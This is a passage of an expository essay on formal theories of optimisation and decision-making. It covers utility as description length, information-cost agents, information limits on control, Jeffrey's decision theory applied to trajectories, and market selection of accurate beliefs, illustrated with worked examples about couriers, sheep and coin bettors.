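The last section measured bits by comparing a result with a default distribution. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth obtained bits from the utility function alone. He showed that maximising expected utility amounts to making the world easy to describe, in a code that gives short descriptions to the states the agent wants. If only a few states can have short descriptions, this looks like the missing connection between choosing well and steering the world into a few of its possible states.

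### From utilities to code lengths

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible outcome. To keep the average string short, we give the shortest strings to the most common outcomes, as Morse code does by using a single dot for "e". The ideal length for an outcome with probability q is −log₂ q bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/4 gets 2 bits. The ideal length need not be a whole number, because encoding many outcomes together can bring the average length per outcome as close to the ideal average as we like.

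Wentworth fits the code to what the agent wants, where we would normally fit it to how often things happen. Suppose a bookseller posts an atlas, which may get lost, arrive late or arrive on time, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 1, 2 and 4, and dividing these by their sum, 7, gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These probabilities serve only to construct a code, not to predict what will happen to the atlas.

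| | Utility | Probability | Code length (bits) | Code length if utilities double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 | 4.39 |
| Late | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 | 2.39 |
| On time | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

In general, let q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. The code length of x is then

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x),

so each unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter. If we average over the outcomes, using the probabilities that an action really gives them, we get

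expected code length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

Z is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected code length. For example, a courier who is always late gives the bookseller an expected utility of 1 and an expected code length of 1.81 bits. A courier who is on time 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses the parcel gives her an expected utility of 1.2 and an expected code length of 1.61 bits. She should choose the second courier on either calculation. We can also convert in the other direction, by taking any code and defining an outcome's utility as minus the length of its codeword.

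### Why the bits are not a natural unit

Moving from a lost atlas to a punctual one saves 2 bits. If we double every utility, the same move saves 4 bits, although the bookseller's preferences have not changed. Multiplying her utilities by any positive number α makes the saving 2α bits. Adding a constant to every utility has no effect, because it cancels when we divide by Z. The code lengths therefore depend on the utility scale's arbitrary unit but not on its arbitrary zero. Wentworth noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each α.

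Ortega and Braun derived the same conversion twelve years earlier, in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), from three requirements: rewards are real numbers, more probable events have higher rewards, and rewards add up. For example, the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given the coffee. Because probabilities multiply where rewards add, the reward of an event with probability P must be k·log P for some positive k. The requirements don't determine k, which only sets the units.

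One reader of Wentworth's post imagined someone who likes three quarters of the possible states of the world and hates the rest. Satisfying her narrows the possibilities by only log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, however strongly she feels. Wentworth welcomed this result, saying that such a large target takes little optimisation to hit and that compression gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small. But the 0.42 bits come from Yudkowsky's measure, with every state equally likely by default. If she gives liked states a utility of 1 and hated ones 0, moving from a random state to a liked one raises her expected utility from 0.75 to 1. That shortens the expected length in Wentworth's code by 0.25 bits, or by 0.5 bits if we double the utilities.

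For any default, the bits saved are α times the gain in expected utility. The six conditions on a measure require this form, and we can still choose α.

### Does the agent want the world to match the code?

Wentworth also splits the expected code length into two parts. If p is the actual distribution of outcomes,

expected code length = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of p, the shortest average length that any code can achieve. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits we use because the code is designed for q instead of p.

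The agent is trying to make the world look like q only if she can't affect the entropy. If the bookseller's parcels matched q exactly, the divergence would be zero and the entropy 1.38 bits. If they always arrived on time, the divergence would be 0.81 bits and the entropy zero. She prefers the second case because its total length is shorter, even though it doesn't resemble q very closely.

Wentworth avoids this by putting more into the description. Suppose it records how each courier's day went, whichever one the bookseller hires, as well as what happened to her parcel. The total entropy is then the same for both choices, so only the divergence can differ. This preserves the idea of matching a model, but the model now covers events that she doesn't care about.

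### Infinitely many outcomes

The construction always works for a finite set of outcomes with finite utilities. With infinitely many outcomes, it works only if the sum Z is finite. If someone is indifferent between infinitely many outcomes, Z is infinite, and no probability distribution can give them all the same nonzero probability. Ortega and Braun state their theorem for utilities with an upper limit, but their proof also needs a finite sum, which an upper limit doesn't guarantee.

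Whether a code exists can even depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. Suppose a delay of n days has utility −log₂ n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then 2^u is 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no code. Doubling the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged, but the terms become 1/n², which add up to about 1.64, so there is a code.

A lack of a lower limit on utility is not a problem by itself, since a code's strings can be arbitrarily long, but utilities with no upper limit cannot be encoded, because no string is shorter than zero bits. For example, a collector who always wants one more stamp would need a shorter description for every extra stamp.

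Wentworth responds by capping the number of stamps and then raising the cap. If each stamp is worth 1 and the cap is 10, ten stamps take about 1 bit to describe and nine take about 2. With a cap of 100, ten stamps take about 91 bits and nine take about 92. As the cap rises, both lengths grow without limit, but the difference stays at one bit. These differences are enough to compare gambles with finite expected utilities, but once the cap is removed, they no longer come from a code that gives each outcome a description length.

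### A code for every behaviour

Wentworth hoped that his version would give utility functions more meaning. But he allows any utility function, and every behaviour maximises some utility function. A rock lying still, for example, maximises one that is highest when the rock lies still. The corresponding code assigns a short string to that outcome, so the rock's lying still makes the world's description as short as possible.

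Ortega and Braun's theorem makes the problem easy to see because it can be used to derive rewards from behaviour. They suggest that a system without an explicit reward may still reveal preferences, since some histories may be more probable because the system finds them more desirable. Their formula then assigns a reward to every event with positive probability. It implies that the walker who leaves her umbrella behind and gets soaked every day likes getting wet.

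Under Wentworth's definition, an optimiser must also take in some settings, such as the choice of courier, and return settings with a shorter expected code length, unless the original ones were already the best. It should do this from many starting points, which resembles Flint's requirement of robustness. If we fix the code in advance, a rock, which leaves all the settings unchanged, will usually not qualify. But if we may choose the code afterwards, we can give every outcome a string of the same length. Every setting is then already the best, so the rock counts as an optimiser.

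### When information has a price

So far we have assumed that the agent can find the best action without using any resources. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, consider agents that must use resources to find it. In their example, an antelope facing a predator would probably be eaten before it had considered every escape route.

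The antelope starts with habits, which are probabilities p₀ of taking each route. It can change these to other probabilities p, at a cost proportional to the divergence between them. Measured in bits, it maximises

Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·D(p‖p₀),

and the solution is

p\*(x) = p₀(x)·2^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x)·2^(βU(x)).

We can check this by solving the second formula for U and substituting it into the first. The quantity to maximise becomes (log₂ Z − D(p‖p\*))/β, which for positive β is highest when p equals p\*.

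Suppose three routes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the antelope's habit is to take each equally often, and β is 1.

| | Chances of the three routes | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow habit | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ortega and Braun's solution | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1.43 | 0.21 | 1.22 |
| Always take the best route | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The solution has the same probabilities as the bookseller's code. The antelope matches them because, when its habits are uniform, the information cost exactly cancels the entropy term in Wentworth's formula, whereas the bookseller preferred certain success because it gave her a lower entropy. The antelope also does better by choosing at random than by settling on any one route. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser never needs to randomise, because a mixture of options has the average of their values,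 which can't exceed the value of the best option.

1/β is analogous to temperature in physics. As β grows, the antelope comes closer to always taking the best route, and as β falls to zero, it goes back to its habits. If β is negative, it favours the worst routes. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) describes a parameter of this kind as a conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. Here, one bit corresponds to 1/β units of utility.

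The utility deducted per bit fixes the scale of the utilities. If we double the antelope's utilities and leave this deduction unchanged, the antelope takes the best route 76 per cent of the time instead of 57. Doubling now changes its behaviour because the benefits have doubled while the deduction for finding them has not. If we use the deduction for one bit as the unit of utility, β is 1 and only the choice of zero remains arbitrary.

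However, the unit depends on how much work the agent must do to set a bit, not just on what it wants. Ortega and Braun point out that we can store one bit in the position of a molecule, the face of a coin, a door that is open or shut, or the direction of a train. Setting the bit takes far more work for a train than for a molecule.

We also can't infer β from the antelope's choices alone, because doubling its utilities changes those choices in the same way as doubling β. Ortega and Braun prove more generally that a change in the utilities can always offset a change in temperature.

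So we need another way to measure how much work a choice takes, such as counting how many options the agent examines. Ortega and Braun relate β to how many numbered balls someone draws from an urn when she keeps the highest. An antelope that looked at two routes at random, possibly the same one twice, and took the better would take the best route 56 per cent of the time, the middle one 33 per cent and the worst 11 per cent. These figures are close to, but not the same as, the chances at β = 1, which are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Ortega and Braun prove that the two kinds of choice become almost identical as β and the number of draws grow, though this is partly because both almost always pick the best option by then.

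The search also avoids a regress. Working out the ideal trade-off would be harder than finding the best route, but the antelope can just look around until it runs out of time. An observer can then describe its choices with the formula.

### How much observation can help

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* gives a different result about the value of information. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and you may turn it over or leave it. If you can't look, nothing you do will make the result more predictable. If you look and turn the coin over whenever it shows tails, it always ends up heads, so you learn one bit and remove one bit of entropy. If you misread the coin one time in ten, you learn only 0.53 bits and remove the same amount of entropy.

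In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the general limit is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

X is the state before the action A, and Y is the state afterwards. I(X; A) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information about the initial state that the action contains. B is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind policy, one that ignores the state, can achieve across all starting distributions. For the coin, B is zero.

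The proof considers one action at a time. In the cases where a sighted policy takes action a, it acts like a blind policy that always takes a, so it reduces the entropy by at most B. Averaged over actions, this means that H(X|A) − H(Y|A) is at most B. Ignoring which action was taken cannot lower the final entropy, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X) − H(Y) is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B, where H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between X and A.

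B has to cover every starting distribution, as *Proof Explained* shows with a game about guessing a string of five binary digits. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose the starting string is equally likely to be 10101 or 11111. A player who sees it learns one bit and removes one bit of entropy. A blind player does best by guessing one of the two, which raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits, so one bit of observation improves the result by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B is zero, the entropy reduction a blind player can achieve when the string is certain from the start.

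An outcome can have low entropy and still be a failure. For example, a courier who loses every parcel is perfectly predictable. *Proof Explained* therefore examines whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility. If we replace the reduction in entropy with the gain in expected utility, the information term becomes unnecessary. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a policy's gain is an average of its gains for each combination of state and action. A blind policy can achieve the highest of these gains if we let it start in the corresponding state, so no sighted policy can beat B, even without the information term.

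For example, suppose a safe has 1,000 equally likely combinations, and opening it is worth 1. A blind policy opens it one time in 1,000. But B lets us choose a starting distribution in which the combination is certain to be 123, and a blind policy that enters 123 then gains 1. So the limit is only that nobody can do better than someone who knows the combination. Switching to Wentworth's code doesn't help, because expected length in a fixed code is linear too. Entropy is not linear, because it is the expected length in the best code for each distribution, and that code changes with the distribution.

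If we keep the starting distribution fixed, the amount of information limits the gain in expected utility, but the limit also depends on the stakes. Learning how a coin landed raises the expected value of a bet on it by half the prize, whether the prize is worth 1 or 1,000. More generally, compare a policy that observes the state with one that takes each action with the same overall frequency but ignores the state. If R is the gap between the best and worst utilities, Pinsker's inequality implies that the first policy's advantage is at most about 0.59·R·√I, where I is the mutual information in bits between state and action. Doubling every utility doubles R, so a bit of information has no fixed value in utility until something else sets the scale.

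## Putting probabilities and utilities on the paths of a physical system

Flint's definition of optimisation concerns only how the world gets from one state to the next, which a code that gives short descriptions to good outcomes doesn't describe. In August 2022 Herrmann, Lopez-Wild and their two colleagues tried to express both expected utility and optimisation in terms of trajectories, the complete paths a system could take through its configuration space. An agent with probabilities and utilities for trajectories can compare gambles over them, and an observer can check which trajectories reach a target.

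### From states to trajectories

Suppose a sheep starts in a field, from which a lane leads to a pen. A shepherd is going to note where the sheep is after one minute and again after two. Before she does anything to influence it, she gives the possible trajectories these probabilities and utilities:

| Start | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Field | Field | 1/4 | 0 |
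| Field | Field | Lane | 1/4 | 3 |
| Field | Lane | Field | 1/4 | 0 |
| Field | Lane | Lane | 1/8 | 3 |
| Field | Lane | Pen | 1/8 | 5 |

The probability that the sheep is in the lane depends on the times considered. It is 1/2 at minute 1, 3/8 at minute 2, and 3/4 at either minute or both. The group argued that a question about the probability of a state is usually an imprecise question about the trajectories that pass through it during some period. So they gave probabilities to trajectories first and derived the probabilities of states from them.

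In this construction, an event is a set of trajectories. The basic events have the form "at time t, the system is in region B", and the others are built by combining countably many of these with "not", "and" and "or". When time is discrete, the trajectories may include impossible jumps, such as from the field straight to the pen, because these can be given probability zero. When time is continuous, there are too many moments for any such combination to express "the path has no jumps", so the construction starts from continuous paths only.

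The shepherd in the table cares only about where the sheep ends up, but a utility for a whole trajectory can also depend on the route. If she valued each minute separately, she could add up the values along the path, or integrate them if time were continuous.

### Jeffrey's theory of decision

To get from trajectories to decisions, the group used a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, with much of the mathematics supplied by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In this theory, an agent has probabilities, utilities and preferences over a single kind of thing, propositions, some of which may be about her own actions, whereas Savage's theory treats states, outcomes and acts as three separate kinds of thing. A set of trajectories can serve as the proposition that the system takes one of them.

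Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. If a proposition p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁|p) + … + Des(pₙ)·P(pₙ|p),

where P(p₁|p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. Take the proposition that the sheep is in the lane at minute 1. It can come true in two ways, with the sheep in the pen a minute later or not. Given that the sheep is in the lane, the chance that it goes on to the pen is 1/4, and that is worth 5. Otherwise it is back in the field two times in three, worth 0, or still in the lane, worth 3, so this half of the split has a desirability of 1. The whole proposition is therefore worth

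5 · 1/4 + 1 · 3/4 = 2.

By the same calculation, the sheep being in the field at minute 1 is worth 1.5. The group first wrote the formula with P(p|p₁) in place of P(p₁|p). A reader pointed out that P(p|p₁) is always 1, which would make the lane worth 5 + 1 = 6, more than the pen. Herrmann gives the correct version in his dissertation.

The theory also has a representation theorem, whose main axiom, averaging, concerns two propositions that cannot both be true. If the shepherd prefers A to B, she must prefer A to "A or B", and "A or B" to B. Another axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether she thinks two equally desirable, incompatible propositions are equally likely. She joins each of them by "or" to a third proposition that is more or less desirable than they are. If she is indifferent between the two results, she thinks the original two are equally likely. The axiom requires the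 test to give the same answer whichever third proposition she uses. Bolker proved that if preferences obey these axioms and some technical conditions, there are probabilities and utilities for which the preferences rank propositions by desirability.

The group did not need this theorem to get started, because they began with probabilities and utilities and derived the preferences from them. In his notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision* (1998), Bolker gives this construction as the standard example of preferences that average: take a function, here the utility of a trajectory, and rank sets by its expected value. However, Bolker's theorem requires that every proposition can be divided further, whereas the group wanted desirability to depend ultimately on single trajectories, which cannot be divided. Herrmann later wrote that philosophers make too much of this requirement, since one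 can still recover a utility function defined on individual possible worlds.

Savage's theory is less suitable here because it requires the agent to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states. Ten states and ten outcomes already give ten billion acts. Many are absurd, such as Jeffrey's example of a coin that brings thermonuclear war next week if it lands heads and fine weather if it doesn't. An agent who took this gamble seriously would have to change her mind about what causes wars, and so would change the probabilities that the ranking is supposed to measure. Jeffrey's theory requires her to rank only the propositions she can form with "not", "and" and "or" from ones she already considers.

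The drawback is that the shepherd can't combine propositions as freely as von Neumann and Morgenstern combine lotteries. She would rather have the sheep in the pen at minute 2 than in the lane. But "pen or field" is worth only 1 to her, because the field is four times as likely as the pen, while "lane or field" is worth about 1.29. In Herrmann's more dramatic example, he would prefer a billion Canadian dollars to fine weather next week, but he would rather learn "nuclear war or fine weather" than "nuclear war or I get the billion", because the billion is so unlikely.

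A difference that matters more for optimisation is that an agent's preferences determine her probabilities in Savage's theory but usually not in Jeffrey's. Suppose we change the probabilities of the pen, the lane and the field at minute 2 from 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2 to 3/11, 6/11 and 2/11, and their utilities from 5, 3 and 0 to 10, 9 and 0. "Pen or field" is now worth 6 and "lane or field" 6.75, so the shepherd still prefers "lane or field", and all her other preferences also stay the same. So we can't tell from the shepherd's preferences alone whether she gives the pen a probability of 1/8 or 3/11. We can settle this by assuming that her utilities have no upper or lower limit, or by also asking her which propositions she is more confident in.

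### Whose configuration space?

The group proposed using probability to measure how small a target set is. The pen is small because the sheep has only a 1/8 chance of ending up there. Measuring size this way brings Flint's definition close to Yudkowsky's measure.

The sheep will follow only one of the five trajectories, so we need to say whose probabilities these are. *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects*, the group's June 2022 list, attributes to Herrmann and Lopez-Wild the view that probabilities are an agent's degrees of belief and that possibilities are whatever is possible as far as she knows. On this view, the configuration space is part of an agent's model of the world. It contains the states she thinks are possible, its trajectories are the histories she can imagine, and the target is a goal that some agent has chosen.

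This helps with the objection that adding ten self-resetting switches makes a system look like a far more powerful optimiser. The group thought such additions would look unmotivated if the space had to be somebody's actual picture of the system. Measuring size by probability also helps, because if the shepherd knows the switches will be off, "sheep in the pen and all switches off" is exactly as likely as "sheep in the pen".

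But measuring size by probability brings a new difficulty, because the better an observer understands that something is steering a system towards a target, the larger the target looks. Suppose a walker can see the sheep and thinks there is an even chance that a shepherd is at work behind the hedge. She expects the sheep to reach the pen with probability 1/8 if there is no shepherd and 7/8 if there is, which gives 1/2 overall. If the shepherd then stands up, her probability rises to 7/8. Since probability is the only measure of size available, the pen now counts as most of the space.

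The obvious answer is to use a default distribution with no shepherd. One member of the group had some sympathy for this when the agent's presence is uncertain, because the walker can then suppose that the shepherd is absent. But he did not think it defined an optimising system, since once we assume that such a system is there, the target is large and the system no longer counts as optimising. When the agent's presence is not in doubt, the group had no principled way to construct the default.

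A reader proposed using entropy instead, so that an optimiser is powerful if we learn little from seeing the final state. The group replied that entropy also depends on how we describe the space, at least when states vary continuously. If the sheep is equally likely to be anywhere along a 100-metre lane, the usual continuous version of entropy is about 6.6 bits if we measure in metres and about −3.3 bits in kilometres. We can avoid this by measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution, but then we have to choose the reference.

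Later work by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein makes the difficulty sharper. Their *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) sets two requirements for a model of an agent who sees herself as part of nature. The model should include everything she can think about, including her own choices (richness), and leave out whatever she is certain won't happen (austerity). They argue that Jeffrey's theory does better than Savage's on both. But once the walker is certain that the shepherd is there, austerity removes "there is no shepherd" from her model, and with it the probability that made the pen a small target.

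A reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents this attitude to counterfactuals as an advantage. Suppose someone chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and picks the empty one. When she says she should have picked the other, the useful part of her thought may be about which room to enter next time. Similarly, the walker could take her 1/8 from other fields that may have no shepherd. That would give her a default, though it would depend on which fields she thought similar enough.

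### Three ways to act on a trajectory

So far the shepherd only has opinions about the sheep. To compare her with a worse decision-maker, the group had to define what it means for her to act, and considered three possibilities.

At certain times, she might choose which of several mutually exclusive propositions to make true, picking the most desirable. If she can decide where the sheep is at minute 1, she puts it in the lane, because a desirability of 2 is higher than 1.5.

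She might instead choose the dynamics, the rules by which the system moves. For example, she could shut a gate between the lane and the field, so that a sheep in the lane can't go back. If the sheep is then equally likely to stay in the lane or go on to the pen, its chance of reaching the pen by minute 2 rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and her expected utility rises from 1.75 to 2.75. To include this choice in Jeffrey's theory, the group would have to add propositions about which dynamics hold.

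The shepherd might instead be part of the system. Each state then describes her body and brain as well as the sheep, and nobody outside the system chooses anything. To study a shepherd with a certain structure, an observer keeps only the trajectories that start with such a shepherd in the field. The group would then want to show that the more closely her structure resembles that of an expected-utility maximiser, the more robust the system is. This option is closest to Flint's approach, which counted the builders and the bricks as one system, but the group found it the least natural fit with Jeffrey's theory. It also requires a way to recognise an expected-utility maximiser from its physical structure, a problem Ngo thought nobody had solved.

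These notions can lead to different advice. Suppose the sheep usually wanders into the lane on days when a neighbour has filled the trough in the pen. Finding the sheep in the lane is then good news about the pen, which makes its being there more desirable. But if the shepherd drives the sheep into the lane, that doesn't fill the trough. Under evidential decision theory, the rule Jeffrey first proposed, she chooses whatever would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her act would bring about. Herrmann and his co-authors point out that Jeffrey's framework can accommodate either rule.

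The group hoped to find conditions under which choosing along the way and fixing a decision-making mechanism at the start would lead to the same choices. They liked a reader's suggestion to connect the two by treating the agent's choice, or her rule for turning information into a choice, as a fact that is true of the trajectory from the beginning but has no effects until she acts on it.

All this assumes that we know what the shepherd can choose. In his dissertation, Herrmann objects that Jeffrey's theory, like Savage's, needs somebody outside the model to list the agent's options. His remedy, which he calls desirability tracking, is to look for control in the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the shepherd wants the sheep in the pen if a storm is coming and in the field otherwise. If she believes she has complete control, she is certain that the sheep will be in the pen if she learns of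 a storm and in the field if she doesn't.

If she can try to pen the sheep but might fail, her learning of the storm should still make them more likely to end up in the pen than the storm alone does. Sheep sometimes take shelter by themselves, so she might think they have a 60 per cent chance of ending up there if there is a storm, whether or not she hears about it, and a 90 per cent chance if she does hear. The difference reflects her influence. Herrmann treats this increase in probability as necessary for control, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. If she learned of storms from a siren that also frightened the sheep into the pen, the probabilities would be the same even if she did nothing.

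### Do more options make success more reliable?

The group conjectured, but did not prove, that the system becomes a more robust optimiser as the set of acts available to an expected-utility maximiser grows. Herrmann had not posted a sequel on the forum by March 2025. The tests below are simple illustrations and do not come from the group.

More options can't lower the shepherd's expected utility, as she calculates it, because she can ignore the new ones. Finer control over events can't lower it either, because the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it can come true, and at least one of those ways must be as good as the average. If she can put the sheep in the lane at minute 1, her expected utility is 2. If she can also decide where the sheep goes next, she can raise it to 5.

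The conjecture holds most simply if her utility is 1 for every trajectory that ends in the target and 0 for every other, and if her probabilities are correct. Her expected utility is then

1 · P(target) + 0 · (1 − P(target)) = P(target),

so whatever maximises one maximises the other, and a new option can never reduce her chance of success.

Even here, a higher chance of success is not quite the same as robustness to disturbances. Suppose a hillside path gets a sheep home 95 per cent of the time in any weather. Someone then builds a footbridge that gets it home 99 per cent of the time on ordinary nights but never in a flood. Floods come one night in a thousand, and the shepherd has to choose a route before she knows whether there will be one. She switches to the bridge because it succeeds 98.9 per cent of the time overall, but the system now always fails in a flood, when it used to succeed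 95 per cent of the time. The group regarded a disturbance as equivalent to restarting the system from a different state, so we can also describe this as a loss from the basin of attraction.

With other utilities, the chance of success itself can fall. Suppose a ten-minute hailstorm is starting, and the shepherd's utility is the number of minutes the sheep spends under cover in the pen, which adds up along a trajectory. The route by the lane takes six minutes and never fails, so it is worth 4. She then notices that the sheep could jump the stream. Half the time it would be in the pen at once, which is worth 10, and half the time it would be stuck on the bank until the storm ended, which is worth 0.

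| | Expected utility | Chance of at least 4 minutes under cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lane only | 4 | 1 |
| Lane or stream | 5 | 1/2 |

She chooses the stream. Her beliefs are correct and the new option has raised her expected utility from 4 to 5, but the sheep now reaches the pen during the storm only half the time instead of always. The general reason, described in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), is that a perfectly rational agent is indifferent between two actions with the same expected utility, even if one has a far wider spread of results. Expected-utility theory doesn't make her value reliability for its own sake, so she will give it up for a slightly higher expected utility.

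The group also left open whether expected-utility maximisers take shorter paths to their targets, as a robot hand might solve a Rubik's cube in as few turns as possible. In this example, the shepherd has a reason to hurry only if she cares how long the sheep takes as well as where it ends up. If she does, she is willing to risk the sheep not arriving in time.

A weaker version of the conjecture holds if utility has an upper limit. Suppose someone builds a covered bridge that always takes the sheep straight to the pen. The shepherd's expected utility rises to 10, the maximum, and her chance of success returns to 1. Even with an expected utility of 9.9, she would fall short of 10 by only 0.1 on average, so results below 9 could happen at most one time in ten. An agent with correct beliefs and enough options to come close to the best possible expected utility is therefore reliable at getting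 nearly the best result, even though some of the options it gained along the way may have made it less reliable. If utility has no upper limit, as for Flint's people who always want more money, there is no best result to approach, and the agent will always give up a sure thing for a new gamble with a large enough prize.

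## When choosing well by one's own beliefs leads to success

The shepherd's reliability depended on correct beliefs. Few agents start with those, so it matters how wrong their beliefs can be while they still do well. Betting is a good first example because it lets us measure the harm of a false belief in money.

### Two bettors and a fair coin

Iris and Owen bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Iris correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and Owen is certain that it is 0.7. Before each toss, each of them divides all their money between tickets that cost q dollars and pay $1 on heads, and tickets that cost 1 − q dollars and pay $1 on tails. Buying equal numbers of both is the same as not betting. Both value wealth by its logarithm, so doubling their money is worth the same to them however much they have.

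If a bettor believes that heads has probability b and spends a share s of her money on heads, she expects the logarithm of her wealth to change by

b·ln(s/q) + (1 − b)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

This is highest when s = b, whatever the price. So Iris spends half her money on each side, and Owen spends 70 per cent of his on heads. Heads multiplies the ratio of Iris's wealth to Owen's by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The average change per toss, in natural-log units, is

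0.5·ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true chances and Owen's. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 6,100. Owen gets ahead of Iris only if at least 61 of the tosses land heads, which happens less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet both of them maximise expected utility when they bet, and by his own probabilities Owen expects to gain 0.082 units on Iris with every toss.

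These figures describe typical outcomes. The average ratio of Owen's wealth to Iris's never changes, because each toss multiplies it by 1.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. The small chance that an extraordinary run of heads makes Owen far richer than Iris balances the much larger chance that he ends up nearly broke.

### Which traders survive

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked whether markets in general favour people with accurate beliefs. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), they studied traders who all save the same share of their wealth. Such traders do best by maximising expected log wealth using the true probabilities, but Blume and Easley found only a weak link between success and rationality.

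Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, can bet on it at even odds, and wants as much money as possible on average. She should stake everything on heads every time, which raises her expected wealth by 20 per cent per toss. But the first tails will ruin her, so she has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten tosses, even though her beliefs are correct and she maximises expected utility.

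In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save. They assumed that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, that traders are risk-averse and would always pay to avoid having nothing to spend, and that markets are complete, so traders can bet on every relevant event. Under these conditions, traders' survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on how risk-averse they are. If two traders are equally patient but one's beliefs are persistently further from the truth, that trader's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

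The result can fail if any of these conditions fails. If Iris spent 10 per cent of her wealth after each toss and Owen spent 1 per cent of his, her extra spending would set her back 0.095 units per toss relative to him, more than the 0.087 she gains by betting. In incomplete markets, traders with false beliefs can drive out traders with true ones, for instance if their mistakes lead them to save more. When two traders are equally inaccurate, accuracy doesn't determine which one does better. Bettors who put the chance of heads at 0.3 and 0.7 would keep overtaking each other. The coin also doesn't react to the bets, unlike the opposing markets discussed in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026).

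### Leaving room for the truth

Owen loses so much because he is certain. Suppose he instead gives probability 1/10 to the coin being fair and 9/10 to its chance of heads being 0.7, and updates these by Bayes' rule after each toss. His bets are then the same as if he had put a tenth of his money in an account that always bets like Iris, and the rest in an account that always bets as if the chance of heads were 0.7. So if he and Iris start with equal wealth, he can never have less than a tenth of hers.

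In general, if a Bayesian gives prior probability w to the true hypothesis μ, the probability ξ that she gives to any sequence of events x satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x).

Her total loss relative to someone who knew the truth from the start is at most ln(1/w) log units, however long she bets. For Owen this maximum is 2.3 units, which he would otherwise lose in about 26 tosses. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, Bayesians whose priors include the truth have an advantage in complete markets.

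If Owen considered only chances of 0.7 and 0.9, he would become sure of 0.7, which is closer to the truth, and keep losing. This kind of error is harder to escape when an agent's actions affect what it sees. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that settles on whichever of its false theories best fits the data its own behaviour produces. The best action according to that theory may produce more of the same data, so the agent has no reason to change.

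### When the world contains other reasoners

Including the truth in one's prior is easy for a coin but much harder for other people who are also trying to predict you. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs, but don't know each other's strategies. They proved that if every player maximises expected utility and gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth.

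The proof needs only a slightly weaker condition, which is that players give positive probability to anything that has a positive chance of happening, including events that depend on infinitely many outcomes. Owen violates this condition when he is certain that the chance of heads is 0.7. He gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but he gives zero probability to the share of heads settling at one half.

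The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example in which players meet the condition. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then to defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is the same kind of strategy each player expects from the other, so each has allowed for the other being as rational as she is.

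*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this no longer holds if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The best response to the larger set of strategies is outside the set. This is typical, because a Bayesian usually needs more computing power than whatever she is modelling. Two players cannot each have more computing power than the other, and if each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

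Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is this program's chance of printing 1 greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the chance is exactly p. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0, and then print the other one. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

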